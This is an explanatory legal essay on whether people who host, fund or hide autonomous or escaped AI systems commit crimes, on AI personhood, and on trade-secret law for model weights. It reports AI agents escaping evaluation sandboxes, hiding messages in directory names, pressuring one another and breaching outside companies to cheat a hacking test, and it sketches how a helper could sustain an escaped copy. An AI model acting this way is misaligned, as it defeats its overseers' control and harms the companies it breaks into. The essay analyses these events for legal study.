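# Laws on helping autonomous AI systems and on the legal status of AI

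## Persons, things and autonomous AI systems

An autonomous AI system pursues a goal through many actions without a person approving each one. If it has a computer to run on and access to someone's money, it can write and run programs, send messages, register accounts and make payments. Such systems raise two legal questions. The first is whether helping, hosting or hiding one is a crime, or should be. The second is whether the system itself is a thing, a thing with special legal protection, or a legal person with rights of its own.

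The legal status of an AI system affects which crimes someone who helps it could commit. Criminal codes punish people who shelter fugitives, who are persons, and people who receive stolen goods, which are things. A running AI model is a little like both, but neither offence fits it well. No law in force appears to make helping an AI system an offence in itself, although legislators introduced bills on the subject in 2026.

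### Persons and things

Lawyers in the Western tradition divide the world into persons and things. Unlike a thing, a legal person can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. If a man smashes someone else's bicycle, the claim against him belongs to the owner, not the bicycle. The owner may also drop the claim, sell the wreck or throw it away.

Visa Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023) divides nearly all legal persons into two categories. Natural persons are human beings, from birth. Juristic persons are entities, such as companies and states, that the law treats as persons for certain purposes. If a delivery company's van hits a cyclist, for example, the cyclist can sue the company, which pays from its own funds, not its shareholders'. Legal persons can usually own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, but their exact rights and duties vary. A company cannot marry, though American courts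 give companies some constitutional rights under a doctrine that Kurki calls idiosyncratic. Legal personhood can therefore be thought of as a bundle of separate powers and burdens, and a legislature can assign only some of them.

Kurki also distinguishes active from passive legal persons. An adult of sound mind is an active legal person, who runs her own affairs and is responsible for what she does. An infant is a passive one, whose rights are administered by others and whom nobody holds responsible. This distinction is relevant to a popular argument against new kinds of legal person, which is that whoever cannot bear duties cannot have rights. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality and advanced AI, recounts how courts used that argument to refuse personhood to animals whose intelligence they acknowledged. Critics replied that infants and comatose patients bear no such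 duties and remain persons. The critics are logically right, but their reply only removes one objection to granting personhood and doesn't show that it should be granted.

The border between persons and things has moved over time and was never very clear. *From Slaves to Synths?* says that Roman law recognised only the free male citizen as a legal subject and treated slaves as property. Kurki gives a more complicated account, in which Roman slaves could hold property with their master's permission. In the American South before the Civil War, prosecutors could put an enslaved man on trial, and he could appeal his conviction. In England, under the doctrine of coverture, a husband took ownership of his wife's movable goods and managed her land, but needed her consent to dispose of the land. Kurki's account seems the better guide because it shows that legislators and judges assigned some parts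 of legal personhood without others. Those parts could be burdens, as when an enslaved defendant counted as a person for the purpose of punishment.

An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, regardless of whether it is a legal person. A company is a legal person, but nobody thinks that dissolving it hurts it. Most people think that a dog's pain matters, but dogs are legally property. Enslaved people had moral status even while the law denied them most of the rights of persons. Proof that an AI system can suffer would therefore not make it a legal person, and a statute making it a legal person would not show that it can suffer. Philosophers also use "person" in other senses. Kurki cites Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that organised groups of people can be persons but do not claim that such groups matter morally.

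Philosophers disagree about what would give an AI system moral status. They have mostly looked to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. *Artificial Persons* (2026) draws instead on the political philosopher John Rawls, who in *Political Liberalism* describes persons by two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. The paper argues that a system with no feelings could in principle have both powers, and would then be a person in Rawls's sense. One objection is that this leaves out what matters most, which is whether the system can suffer. The paper replies that the objection has things backwards, because personhood is an especially robust form of moral status and brings more than sentience alone can. Readers who think nothing can matter to a being without experience will reject this reply, and their disagreement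 with the paper arises before any question of law.

Kurki lists four questions that people tend to confuse: what it means to be a legal person, which entities are legal persons, which can be, and which should be. *Artificial Persons* bears on the last question, and only indirectly. Under American, British and European law, AI systems today are things, not legal persons, and some American states have written this into statute. An AI system cannot own a bank balance, sign a lease, sue, or stand trial. When it does harm, the victim or the prosecutor has to find a human being or a company to hold responsible. The usual candidates are the developer (the company or person that trained the model) and the operator (the company or person that runs the system and sets it to work). Sometimes neither will be liable, just as nobody is liable for plenty of the harm that people do to one another.

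*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares this treatment of AI as an object with a "fictional" personhood like that of companies. The main benefit of personhood would be that an AI system could have rights and duties, sign contracts, own property and appear in court. The paper also raises the practical difficulty of deciding which object would be the person. A human being is in one place, but an AI system may run on servers in several cities or countries, and even a single running copy may use more than one of them. The person could be the model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, which anyone with enough computing power can run), one running copy, or all the running copies together. The events of July 2026 make this question much more concrete.

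### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into its servers, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was behind most of what followed, and it ran with weaker safeguards than a public product. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

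The sandboxes' only opening was an internal service called Artifactory, from which they could fetch software packages. The agents also used it as a message board, leaving files there for one another, and got it to send requests to the internet on their behalf. The first note dates from 12 May, during training, when an agent asked whether others had found a missing file. On 4 July the traffic brought the service down. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, but the people leading the response did not know the board existed. By 8 July the agents had another one, with messages encoded in directory names.

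On 9 July an agent looking for ExploitGym answers on the web came across an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, was running for a similar test. The agent took control of the application's sandbox and searched it for solutions. It found none, but it now had a base outside OpenAI for later attacks. The next day an agent assembled 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the public internet, and shared them. On 11 and 12 July agents looking for a dataset connected with the test used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, then collected passwords and keys for databases, code repositories and cloud accounts.

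Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, investigated independently. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, they found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) compares this with the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI ran, and reports more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. The agents also had something like management. As its computing budget ran down, the agent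 that created the board passed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources, which handed out jobs.

The agents broke in to cheat on a test called ExploitGym. Greenblatt reports that they had a universal cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Some had read in the published paper on the test that a flag counted only if the agent found it through the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve any agent's score. Some agents noticed that they were out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning that using the leaked credentials was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against reaching the goal.

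Other developers reported similar incidents that summer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to be offline, and Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability at another company. In September Google admitted that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May (The Business Times, *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). The testing contractor Irregular was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases.

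OpenAI calls its incident a warning about "dangerous actions that no human directed". The lack of human direction creates a legal difficulty, because a thing cannot commit a crime. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, doubts that prosecutors could attribute an agent's intention to the company that ran it.

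OpenAI was at least able to end the episode by stopping the test runs and quarantining the model's weights. It would not have that remedy against an escaped copy, meaning a copy of an AI model that runs outside the control of the developer or operator entitled to run it. An escaped copy would also need another source for the things OpenAI provided to its agents, including a computer and someone to pay for it.

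### What a helper can give

Here, a helper is a person, other than the developer or an authorised operator, who gives an AI system computing power, money or accounts, performs physical acts for it, or conceals it. This excludes Irregular, which tested the models on the developers' behalf, and the agents that did most of the helping in July. Criminal law holds responsible anyone who intentionally helps another to commit an offence, so seven hundred people who joined a burglary would face charges as accomplices. The same number of agents could not be charged, because they are things rather than persons.

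An autonomous AI system first needs computing power, because its weights do nothing until a machine runs them. A large model needs expensive hardware, so a helper would more likely rent it from a cloud provider than own it. A helper can also supply computing power in a more limited way, by giving a system that already runs elsewhere a second machine to act from, as Modal's customer did.

Money and accounts tend to go together, and an AI system's actions can depend heavily on them, as one of Anthropic's incidents shows. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to win a hacking exercise that it believed was a simulation. It decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python programs. It needed a PyPI account, which required an e-mail address, which in turn required a telephone number. It looked for a free number, found none, and tried several ways of getting money to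 buy one, all of which failed. It eventually found an e-mail provider that didn't require a number and published the package, which was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers.

A person with a telephone and a few dollars could have removed all those obstacles in minutes. Such registration checks are meant to ensure that a real person is signing up, and a helper who lends a name, phone number or bank card defeats them. The example also shows that the importance of helpers can be overrated, because the model got through without one.

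Physical acts are those that hacking cannot accomplish directly, such as plugging in a server, carrying a drive across a border, signing for a parcel or going to a bank with a passport. Concealment means keeping the provider, the developer or the police from learning what is running and where. Lawyers call it harbouring when someone shelters or conceals a person or thing that the authorities seek. A helper can conceal a system by using false names and giving misleading answers, or just by keeping quiet. Criminal law usually treats silence far more leniently than lying.

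These kinds of help overlap in practice. Someone who opens a cloud account for an AI system in her own name gives the system computing power, a means of payment and an identity at once.

### Why people help

Modal's customer, which gave an attacker a base without knowing that the attacker existed, is the clearest documented case of an unwitting helper. The accounts differ on how the agent got in. OpenAI writes that the agent discovered an exploit. Modal says that the customer had put the application on the open internet without any authentication and had designed it to compile and run code that anyone sent, which would have left the agent little to break. Modal has an interest in showing that its platform held, and it insists that its own isolation worked and that no other customer was affected. But its description of the application is specific, and it fits with an agent that was excited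 to find it could run code there and called this a discovery. For most offences the prosecution must prove a mental element (knowledge, intention, recklessness or negligence), and carelessness about authentication is far from intending to help.

The owners of the 15 computers that ran Claude's package were also unwitting. One was a security company whose scanner installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude's code took the company's credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into its systems. It would be odd to call the company a blameworthy helper, since it was the victim.

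A paid helper might receive a package, pass an identity check or rent out a machine. He might not know that his customer is an AI system, or he might suspect it and prefer not to ask. An AI system with funds, which Mythos 5 lacked, could in principle hire him through the same online services that a small business uses.

Other helpers might act because the system persuaded them. It could pose as an employee locked out of his account, or truthfully say what it was and ask for pity. The July transcripts contain a small example of pressure between agents. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, reasoning that its task did not cover real targets. Another posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI uses this to illustrate how agents could manipulate one another. It is weak evidence of how easily a human would give way, though telephone fraudsters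 also commonly use urgency and confident instructions.

Another kind of helper believes that AI systems have rights. She may have read an argument like the one in *Artificial Persons* and concluded that a company should not be free to switch off a system able to form a conception of the good. The paper's argument is about what is possible in principle, so she must also believe that this particular system qualifies. If she does, she will think she is rescuing it.

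The best way to stop someone from helping an autonomous AI system depends on their motive. An unwitting helper only needs to be told what they are doing. A fine larger than the payment can deter someone who acts for money. Someone who was deceived may stop once the lie is exposed. Someone who helps out of conviction already knows the facts and may see a penalty as a consequence of doing right. Only this last helper's defence would depend on the system's status, because it rests on the claim that the system is more than a thing.

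### A server in her own name

Suppose a developer has trained a closed model, one whose weights it has never released. A copy gets out and runs beyond the developer's control. The woman in this example had no part in how it got out.

The escaped copy needs a server to run on, so she rents one from a commercial cloud provider in her own name and pays the monthly bill from her own bank account. She knows that the copy has escaped and that the developer has not agreed to any of this. She gives the copy no instructions and takes no payment. She does not tell the provider what is running on the server, or tell the developer or the police that she knows where the copy is, and nobody has asked her.

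At first, the copy has harmed no one, and no court or agency has issued a shutdown order, meaning a binding order by a public authority to stop or limit an AI system. Either fact could change while she is still paying. If the model were open, meaning that the developer had published its weights for anyone to download, renting a server to run it would be an ordinary purchase of the kind thousands of hobbyists and companies make.

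## How criminal law treats someone who helps an AI system today

Criminal law applies to helpers mainly through accomplice liability. In American federal law, section 2(a) of title 18, *Principals*, in the U.S. Code (2011) covers anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" the commission of an offence, and makes them punishable as if they had committed it themselves. A getaway driver, for example, is as guilty of a robbery as the person who went in with the gun. But a helper is an accomplice only if someone has committed an offence.

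### An intrusion without an offender

An AI system that breaks into a computer does what a hacker does, so the hacking statutes are the natural place to look for an offence. The main American one is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the firm Ballard Spahr, lists its central offences, including intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information, and knowingly transmitting code that intentionally causes damage. The statute applies to "whoever" does these things. Under the Dictionary Act, which defines common words in federal statutes, "whoever" includes companies and partnerships as well as individuals, but the definition does not list software.

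Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has the same limit. Under section 1, a person is guilty if he causes a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access that he knows is unauthorised. A commentary on the July breach, published on Mondaq, a website for law firms' articles, concludes that the Act does not apply to AI agents. English law does not recognise them as legal persons, and many offences require intent, which the commentator thinks a computer cannot have.

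The argument that an AI system cannot commit a crime because it is not a legal person is stronger than the argument that it lacks intention. One of OpenAI's agents wrote in July that using leaked credentials was arguably unauthorised, and a court might one day accept such text as evidence of something like intention. The court would still have no defendant, because federal criminal law depends on a legal "person" whom prosecutors can charge, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency*. So if the escaped copy on the rented server hacks a company, the woman who pays for the server is not its accomplice under section 2(a), even if she approves of the hack, because the intrusion does not count as a crime for the purposes of that subsection.

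### Innocent agency

Courts have long held people responsible for crimes they get someone else to carry out. An adult who sends a six-year-old to take a purse from a shop counter is the thief, although the child took it. Lawyers call the child an innocent agent. The adult's guilty mind and the child's act together make up the crime, so the prosecution doesn't have to show that anyone else is guilty.

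Section 2(b) of title 18, the federal form of this doctrine, applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offence if he or another person performed it directly. According to the revision notes in the U.S. Code, the rule covers a person who acts through an "innocent agent or instrumentality". It therefore makes little difference whether a court thinks of an AI system as a kind of agent or as a tool.

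The doctrine works well against someone who directs the system. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from another law firm, Alston & Bird, treats a user who tells an agent to break into a computer as a hacker who used a new tool. The advisory is less definite about a user who gives a broad instruction to an agent he knows is good at hacking. A court might then ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough to count as knowing participation. The woman's liability would be uncertain in the same way if she told the copy to find the money for its own rent.

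But she gives no instructions, so a charge under section 2(b) faces two difficulties, causation and wilfulness, of which causation is the easier for a prosecutor. The copy could not attack anyone from her server if she stopped paying for it, and the revision notes cover someone who "assists in the illegal enterprise", provided that she also causes an indispensable element of the offence. Her lawyer would answer that she caused the copy to run, but the copy picked the target. That would be a good answer if the copy were a person, because courts often hold that a responsible adult's free choice breaks the chain of causation, but it is weaker when the copy is a thing. So although denying AI systems personhood protects the helper from one charge, it exposes her slightly more to this one.

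Wilfulness is much harder to prove. Congress added the word "willfully" to the subsection in 1951, and a defendant who wants the copy to survive does not necessarily want it to hack anyone. She is probably guilty as a principal if she rents the server so that the copy can attack a company she hates, but innocent agency doesn't fit her if she rents it out of pity and hopes the copy will do no harm. British law is similar. The Computer Misuse Act also covers someone who causes a computer to perform a function with intent to enable unauthorised access. That seems to cover starting a server for a hacker, but she must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised.

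Under a 2024 provision in the Utah Code's *Culpability Generally*, a person may be guilty of an offence if he commits it with the aid of generative AI, or if he "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" the AI to commit it. StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* presented this as closing a gap. The legislature wrote as though an AI system could commit an offence, which is slightly odd but spares prosecutors an argument about whether one can. The words "otherwise causes" could in principle cover someone who only supplies a server, and the provision, unlike the neighbouring section on drones, does not require the defendant to have control of the system. But Utah defines acting intentionally, with respect to a result, as having a "conscious objective or desire" to cause it, so the provision does not reach a reluctant helper.

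Under an older idea in American law, software is the tool of whoever uses it. Giannini, in *United States Report on Traditional Criminal Law Categories and AI*, quotes an official comment on Louisiana's electronic transactions statute, according to which the employer of a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool has no volition of its own. The drafters added that courts might have to reconsider if programs learned to act autonomously. The statute concerns contracts, so it is only an analogy here, and a loose one because the woman does not employ the copy for anything.

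### When the copy hacks someone and she knows

Suppose the copy breaks into a company's network in March and she reads about it in April. Her rent payments don't make her guilty of that intrusion, because she neither knew of it nor wanted it when she paid up to March, and her May payment came too late to cause it. Her knowledge matters only for later intrusions. The hard case is where she expects more of them and regrets them, but keeps paying because she thinks switching the copy off would be worse.

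No court has decided a criminal case against someone for helping an AI system, but earlier prosecutions of companies that served criminals indicate how courts infer purpose from help. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, an accomplice must take an affirmative step to further the crime with the purpose of seeing it succeed, and knowledge alone is not enough. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted FedEx, alleging that it had kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial without giving a reason. The judge had reportedly doubted that they could prove intent. Staff at Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, rewrote advertisements to disguise what was for sale and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Two Backpage officers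 pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. The main charge, though not aiding and abetting, required a similar intent.

The woman falls somewhere between these companies. FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers, while she deliberately chose to help one copy. But a server is as useful for lawful work as for stealing passwords, and she has not tailored her help to crime. That would change if she moved the copy to a new address each time a victim blocked it. The cloud provider faces less legal risk than FedEx did, because it rents servers to anyone and doesn't know what the copy is doing. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorism, the Supreme Court refused to treat providing generic services that bad actors misuse as aiding and abetting.

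Refusing to read the news would do little to help her, because courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids confirming a fact as knowing it. Alston & Bird illustrate this long-standing doctrine, called wilful blindness, with a 2011 Supreme Court decision. But the doctrine can establish only that she knew, and her defence is that she lacked the purpose.

A prosecutor might therefore look for an offence that requires only recklessness, meaning conscious disregard of a serious risk. Cohen and colleagues point to section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA, which applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". They think it could cover a company that ran a capable hacking agent with its safeguards off. But recklessness is enough only for the damage; the access must be intentional, and nobody in this example intended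 any access.

Offences of causing death are more promising, because the reckless act can be the helper's own. In *People v. Knoller*, which Just Security recounts, a Californian kept two large dogs despite many warnings and about 30 incidents in which they were out of control or threatened people or other dogs. They killed a neighbour, and a jury convicted her of second-degree murder. After appeals over that count, the California Supreme Court held that the malice required was awareness that her conduct endangered someone's life. Her liability did not depend on the dogs committing a crime. If the woman helping the copy kept it running after it had interfered with hospital equipment, and a patient then died, prosecutors could make a similar argument. They could not make it if the copy had only stolen a customer database. Even when people die, juries can be reluctant to convict. In the 1970s,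 the Ford Motor Company's Pinto had a fuel tank that could catch fire in a collision. After three people died in one such fire, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, but the jury acquitted the company.

Conspiracy law adds little to a helper's possible liability. It requires at least two persons to agree to commit an offence, so a woman cannot conspire with a copy of an AI system, because the copy is not a person. Two human helpers could conspire, but only if they agreed to commit a crime, and keeping the copy running is not clearly a crime.

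The federal offence of being an accessory after the fact, in section 3 of title 18, also fits poorly. It applies to someone who knows of an offence and helps the offender in order to hinder their arrest, trial or punishment, and a copy of an AI system cannot be arrested, tried or punished. If a human stole the weights, however, someone who hides the copy to protect the thief could be an accessory, though not if she hides it only for the copy's own sake.

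None of this protects a helper who breaks the law herself. If she lies to a bank to open an account for the copy, she may have committed fraud, regardless of who benefits.

### When the copy only runs

If the copy harms nobody, these rules are even harder to apply to her. There is no offence for her to aid. Section 2(b) requires an act that would be criminal if a person performed it, and running a program on a rented server is not. She has caused no damage, recklessly or otherwise. Her silence towards the developer and the police is not an offence either, because a failure to act is criminal only where there is a legal duty to act, as Sachoulidou explains in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*. Nobody has ordered her to do anything. If the weights count as stolen goods, she may face a charge under property law, but that depends on how the copy got out, not on what it is.

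So no rule of accomplice liability, innocent agency or hacking law covers a person who knowingly keeps an escaped copy running and hidden while it does no harm. These rules probably don't cover her after it has hacked someone either, as long as she gives no directions, does not want the intrusions, and has no reason to think that lives are at risk. This will alarm a developer that regards the copy as dangerous. Sachoulidou, writing about harm by AI systems in general, thinks it better to accept a gap in responsibility than to stretch causation to hold a human responsible, though she favours new legislation overall. The gap is at least consistent with criminal law's general approach, which is not usually to punish people for keeping something dangerous unless a legislature has said so, as legislatures have for explosives.

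### The dispute over the 2026 breaches

The public argument over the summer's breaches is about developers rather than helpers, but the central problem is also finding a human who had the required mental element.

Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, addressed this in September when Senator Josh Hawley questioned him at a congressional hearing. The Los Angeles Times reported that Patel said the bureau should go after people who created models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", and should not punish those who lawfully made something that a criminal later altered. He was describing how the bureau should use its resources, not giving a legal opinion. His example also doesn't fit what happened in July, when no criminal altered anything. Taken literally, his priority would exclude every developer that disclosed a breach, as well as the woman with the server, who created nothing. The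 attorney general, Todd Blanche, said more generally that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law. By late September the FBI had announced no investigation.

Several former officials doubt that a prosecution would succeed. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, shares Kiran Raj's doubts about attributing an agent's intention to a company. He told CyberScoop, for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge under the present statute. The department's policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that, at the time of the conduct, the defendant was "aware of the facts" that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

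Corporate liability also requires a human being with a guilty mind. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, explains that American law holds a company responsible for what its employees do within their jobs and for its benefit, while English law holds it responsible for what its senior managers do. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager, and Slabe concludes that no existing offence squarely fits the breaches.

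Others think that the law is adequate and that prosecutors should use it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would make them read like an indictment complete with a confession. The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but the law can attribute an employee's intention to a company, and whether it can do the same with an AI agent is in dispute. Slabe discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to treat a company's AI systems as employees for this purpose. That would make Ohm's substitution legally sound, but courts or Congress would have to adopt the proposal first.

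In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier asks how the case differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from the laboratory. Robert Morris released the self-copying program in 1988, and it spread across university, government and military computers. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction although he had not meant to do the damage. Cohen and colleagues also rely on this precedent. However, Morris intended the access, since he wrote his worm to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI asked its agents to attack targets inside a test.

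Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by CyberScoop, makes a better argument for prosecution. He says that only the developer in the first incident could claim not to have known its models might do this, and that after several incidents, another would be at least knowing. This goes a little too far, since knowing that agents sometimes break out is different from knowing that a particular agent is about to. But the earlier incidents make recklessness much easier to show. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told the Los Angeles Times that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. However, as with the woman's server, the CFAA's recklessness offence still requires intentional access.

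President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June, directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order does not fill the gap because, as Alston & Bird point out, it does not expand the statute. It also applies to people who use AI to hack, and no one in these cases does that.

The sceptics have the better reading of the CFAA as it stands, at least for the July breach. But they have not shown that every later case would fail, since a developer that ignored clear warnings about a specific agent would be much closer to wilful blindness. Slabe proposes a new offence, under which a company would be guilty if an AI system it had developed and deployed caused serious harm, unless the company proved it had taken reasonable precautions. This offence would not apply to a helper who did not develop the system.

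### California's AB 316

Civil law is less demanding, because a plaintiff who sues for negligence does not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. California's AB 316 also removes one possible defence. As Les Leopold describes it in a Common Dreams article that argues for enforcing existing laws, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in a civil action that the AI acted autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others share the fault.

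A lawsuit over the breaches may test the statute. According to Infostart's *Próbaperek* (2026), a Hungarian report, the American nonprofit LASST is suing OpenAI to stop it from developing or running agents that can enter other people's systems without permission. The plaintiffs cite a Californian law on autonomous systems, apparently AB 316. Infostart describes it as requiring technology companies to take responsibility for such intrusions, which would be a much broader rule than removing a defence. Florida's attorney general has sued separately, and California's has subpoenaed OpenAI, though a subpoena is not a finding that the company broke any rule (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*).

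In March 2026 a federal judge applied the CFAA's civil provisions to an AI agent, ordering Perplexity, an AI company, to stop its shopping agent from entering password-protected parts of Amazon's site, even though the customers had agreed to it. Alston & Bird observe that the judge used ordinary rules on computer access and gave weight to the fact that Amazon had expressly withdrawn its permission. The order is on hold while Perplexity appeals. The case is of limited use against an agent that nobody directs, because Perplexity built its product to do what Amazon objected to.

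If the copy's victim sued the woman with the server in California, they would first argue over whether she had "used" the AI, since she pays for it to run but asks nothing of it. If a court decided that this was use, AB 316 would bar her from arguing in her defense that the copy acted on its own, and she would have to dispute causation and foreseeability instead. Foreseeability would be hard to contest once she had read about the first intrusion. A prosecutor could not use the statute to convict her, because it applies only to civil claims, and the state would still have to prove the mental element of the crime.

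## Escaped and ownerless AI systems under property law

If a prosecutor cannot convict the woman with the server for what the escaped copy does, he might try to convict her for having it. He would not need to show that she helped an offender, only that someone else owns the copy. The owner seems to be the developer, which trained the model and never agreed to part with it.

### What the developer owns

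The developer owns its computers as ordinary physical property. The weights are harder to classify because they are information, and a person can copy them without removing the original.

The developer's best claim is that the weights are a trade secret. The U.S. Code defines the term broadly enough to cover information in nearly any form. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The weights of a closed model easily meet the value requirement, since a competitor would save a great deal of money by having them. The secrecy requirement is easier to dispute after an escape. The woman's lawyer could argue that the escape proves the company did not guard the model properly. But the law requires only reasonable measures, and a secret can get out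 despite them.

Copyright gives the developer a weaker claim. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, and a training program, not a person, sets the numbers in the file. The developer can reply that its engineers chose the data and the method, much as a photographer chooses the scene and the lens. Courts have not settled whether such choices are enough to make the engineers authors.

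Developers also control their models by contract. A business customer that hosts a closed model promises not to pass on the weights, and the developer can sue if it does. The woman has no contract with the developer, only with the cloud provider, which could close her account if she broke its terms but could not have her sent to prison for it.

### Why code may not count as stolen goods

The National Stolen Property Act makes it a federal crime to move goods worth $5,000 or more across state lines while knowing that they were stolen, taken by fraud or converted (wrongly treated as one's own). A companion section covers receiving or possessing such goods. The weights of a leading model are worth far more than $5,000, so the main question is whether they count as goods.

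In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the defendant had shipped bootleg records without the consent of the songs' copyright holders. The government argued that the unauthorised use of the songs made the records stolen goods under the National Stolen Property Act. The Court disagreed, because someone who infringes a copyright does not take physical control of it or wholly deprive the owner of its use, and because the Act requires the goods that cross a state or national border to be the same ones that the thief took.

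The leading case on software is *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer on Goldman Sachs's high-speed trading system, uploaded more than 500,000 lines of its source code to a server in Germany shortly before leaving the firm in June 2009. He later flew to Chicago to meet his new employer, carrying parts of the code on a laptop and a flash drive. A jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to 97 months in prison. The appeals court reversed the conviction because he had taken nothing tangible from Goldman. Storing the code on a flash drive afterwards made no difference, since the code had to be goods when he stole it.

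A year later, in *United States v. Agrawal*, the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a trader who had taken similar code from Société Générale. He had printed thousands of pages of it, according to a law firm's alert, Crowell's *Second Circuit Affirms Conviction for Theft of Computer Code* (2013). Another firm's note, Orrick's *Printing Hard Copies of Stolen Source Code* (2013), treats the printing as the reason he went to prison while the defendant in the earlier case went free.

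This distinction seems silly when the code is worth far more than the paper. The judges in *Aleynikov* acknowledged this about storage devices, but said they would not stretch a statute's plain words to suit the digital age. The Act can cover a human thief who walks out with the developer's hard drive, because the drive is goods, but it would not cover a copy that escapes by itself, because that copy can only leave over a network, as pure data. Three other federal appeals courts have also held that the Act does not cover purely intangible property, though the Supreme Court has never applied *Dowling* to software. English law is similar. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it.

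### The trade secrets offence

Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act in 1996, after courts had held that the older statute did not cover intellectual property. The Act's provision on trade secret theft, section 1832 of title 18, carries up to ten years in prison. It prohibits stealing a trade secret, or taking, concealing, copying, uploading or transmitting one without authorisation. It also applies to anyone who receives, buys or possesses a secret "knowing the same to have been stolen or appropriated, obtained, or converted without authorization".

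The secret must relate to a product or service used, or meant to be used, in trade between American states or with other countries. Aleynikov won on this point too, because the statute then covered only products "produced for or placed in" commerce, and Goldman never meant to sell or license its system. One of the judges, Guido Calabresi, agreed with the result but hoped Congress would rewrite the provision, which it did that December. A model that customers pay to use now clearly qualifies. An internal research model like the one behind most of July's events probably does too, since its weights need only relate to a commercial product or service, and developers use such models to improve the ones they sell.

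The prosecution could also show that the woman possesses the weights, because she controls the account they are stored in. Whether anyone stole them depends on how they got out. If an employee smuggled them out and she knows it, she possesses a stolen secret. If the copy got itself out, there was no thief. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that saying AI systems should follow the law is at present like saying cows should, because the law imposes duties on persons.

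A prosecutor would then rely on the statute's broader words and argue that the copy "obtained" the weights without authorisation. This argument is possible, but a court would have to accept that a thing can obtain itself. The judges in *Aleynikov* said that courts should resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a charge of possession is doubtful when no human took the weights.

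The prosecution would do better to rely on the woman's own acts. Concealing a secret without authorisation is enough, even without an earlier theft, but she rented the server in her own name and nobody has questioned her, so she has concealed little. Copying is a stronger charge. If she uploads the weights to the server herself, she has copied the secret. If she only hands over the login and the copy transfers itself, the federal rule on innocent agents may treat the transfer as her own act. That rule was hard to apply to the copy's hacking because she did not want any hacking, but she rented the server because she wanted the copy on it.

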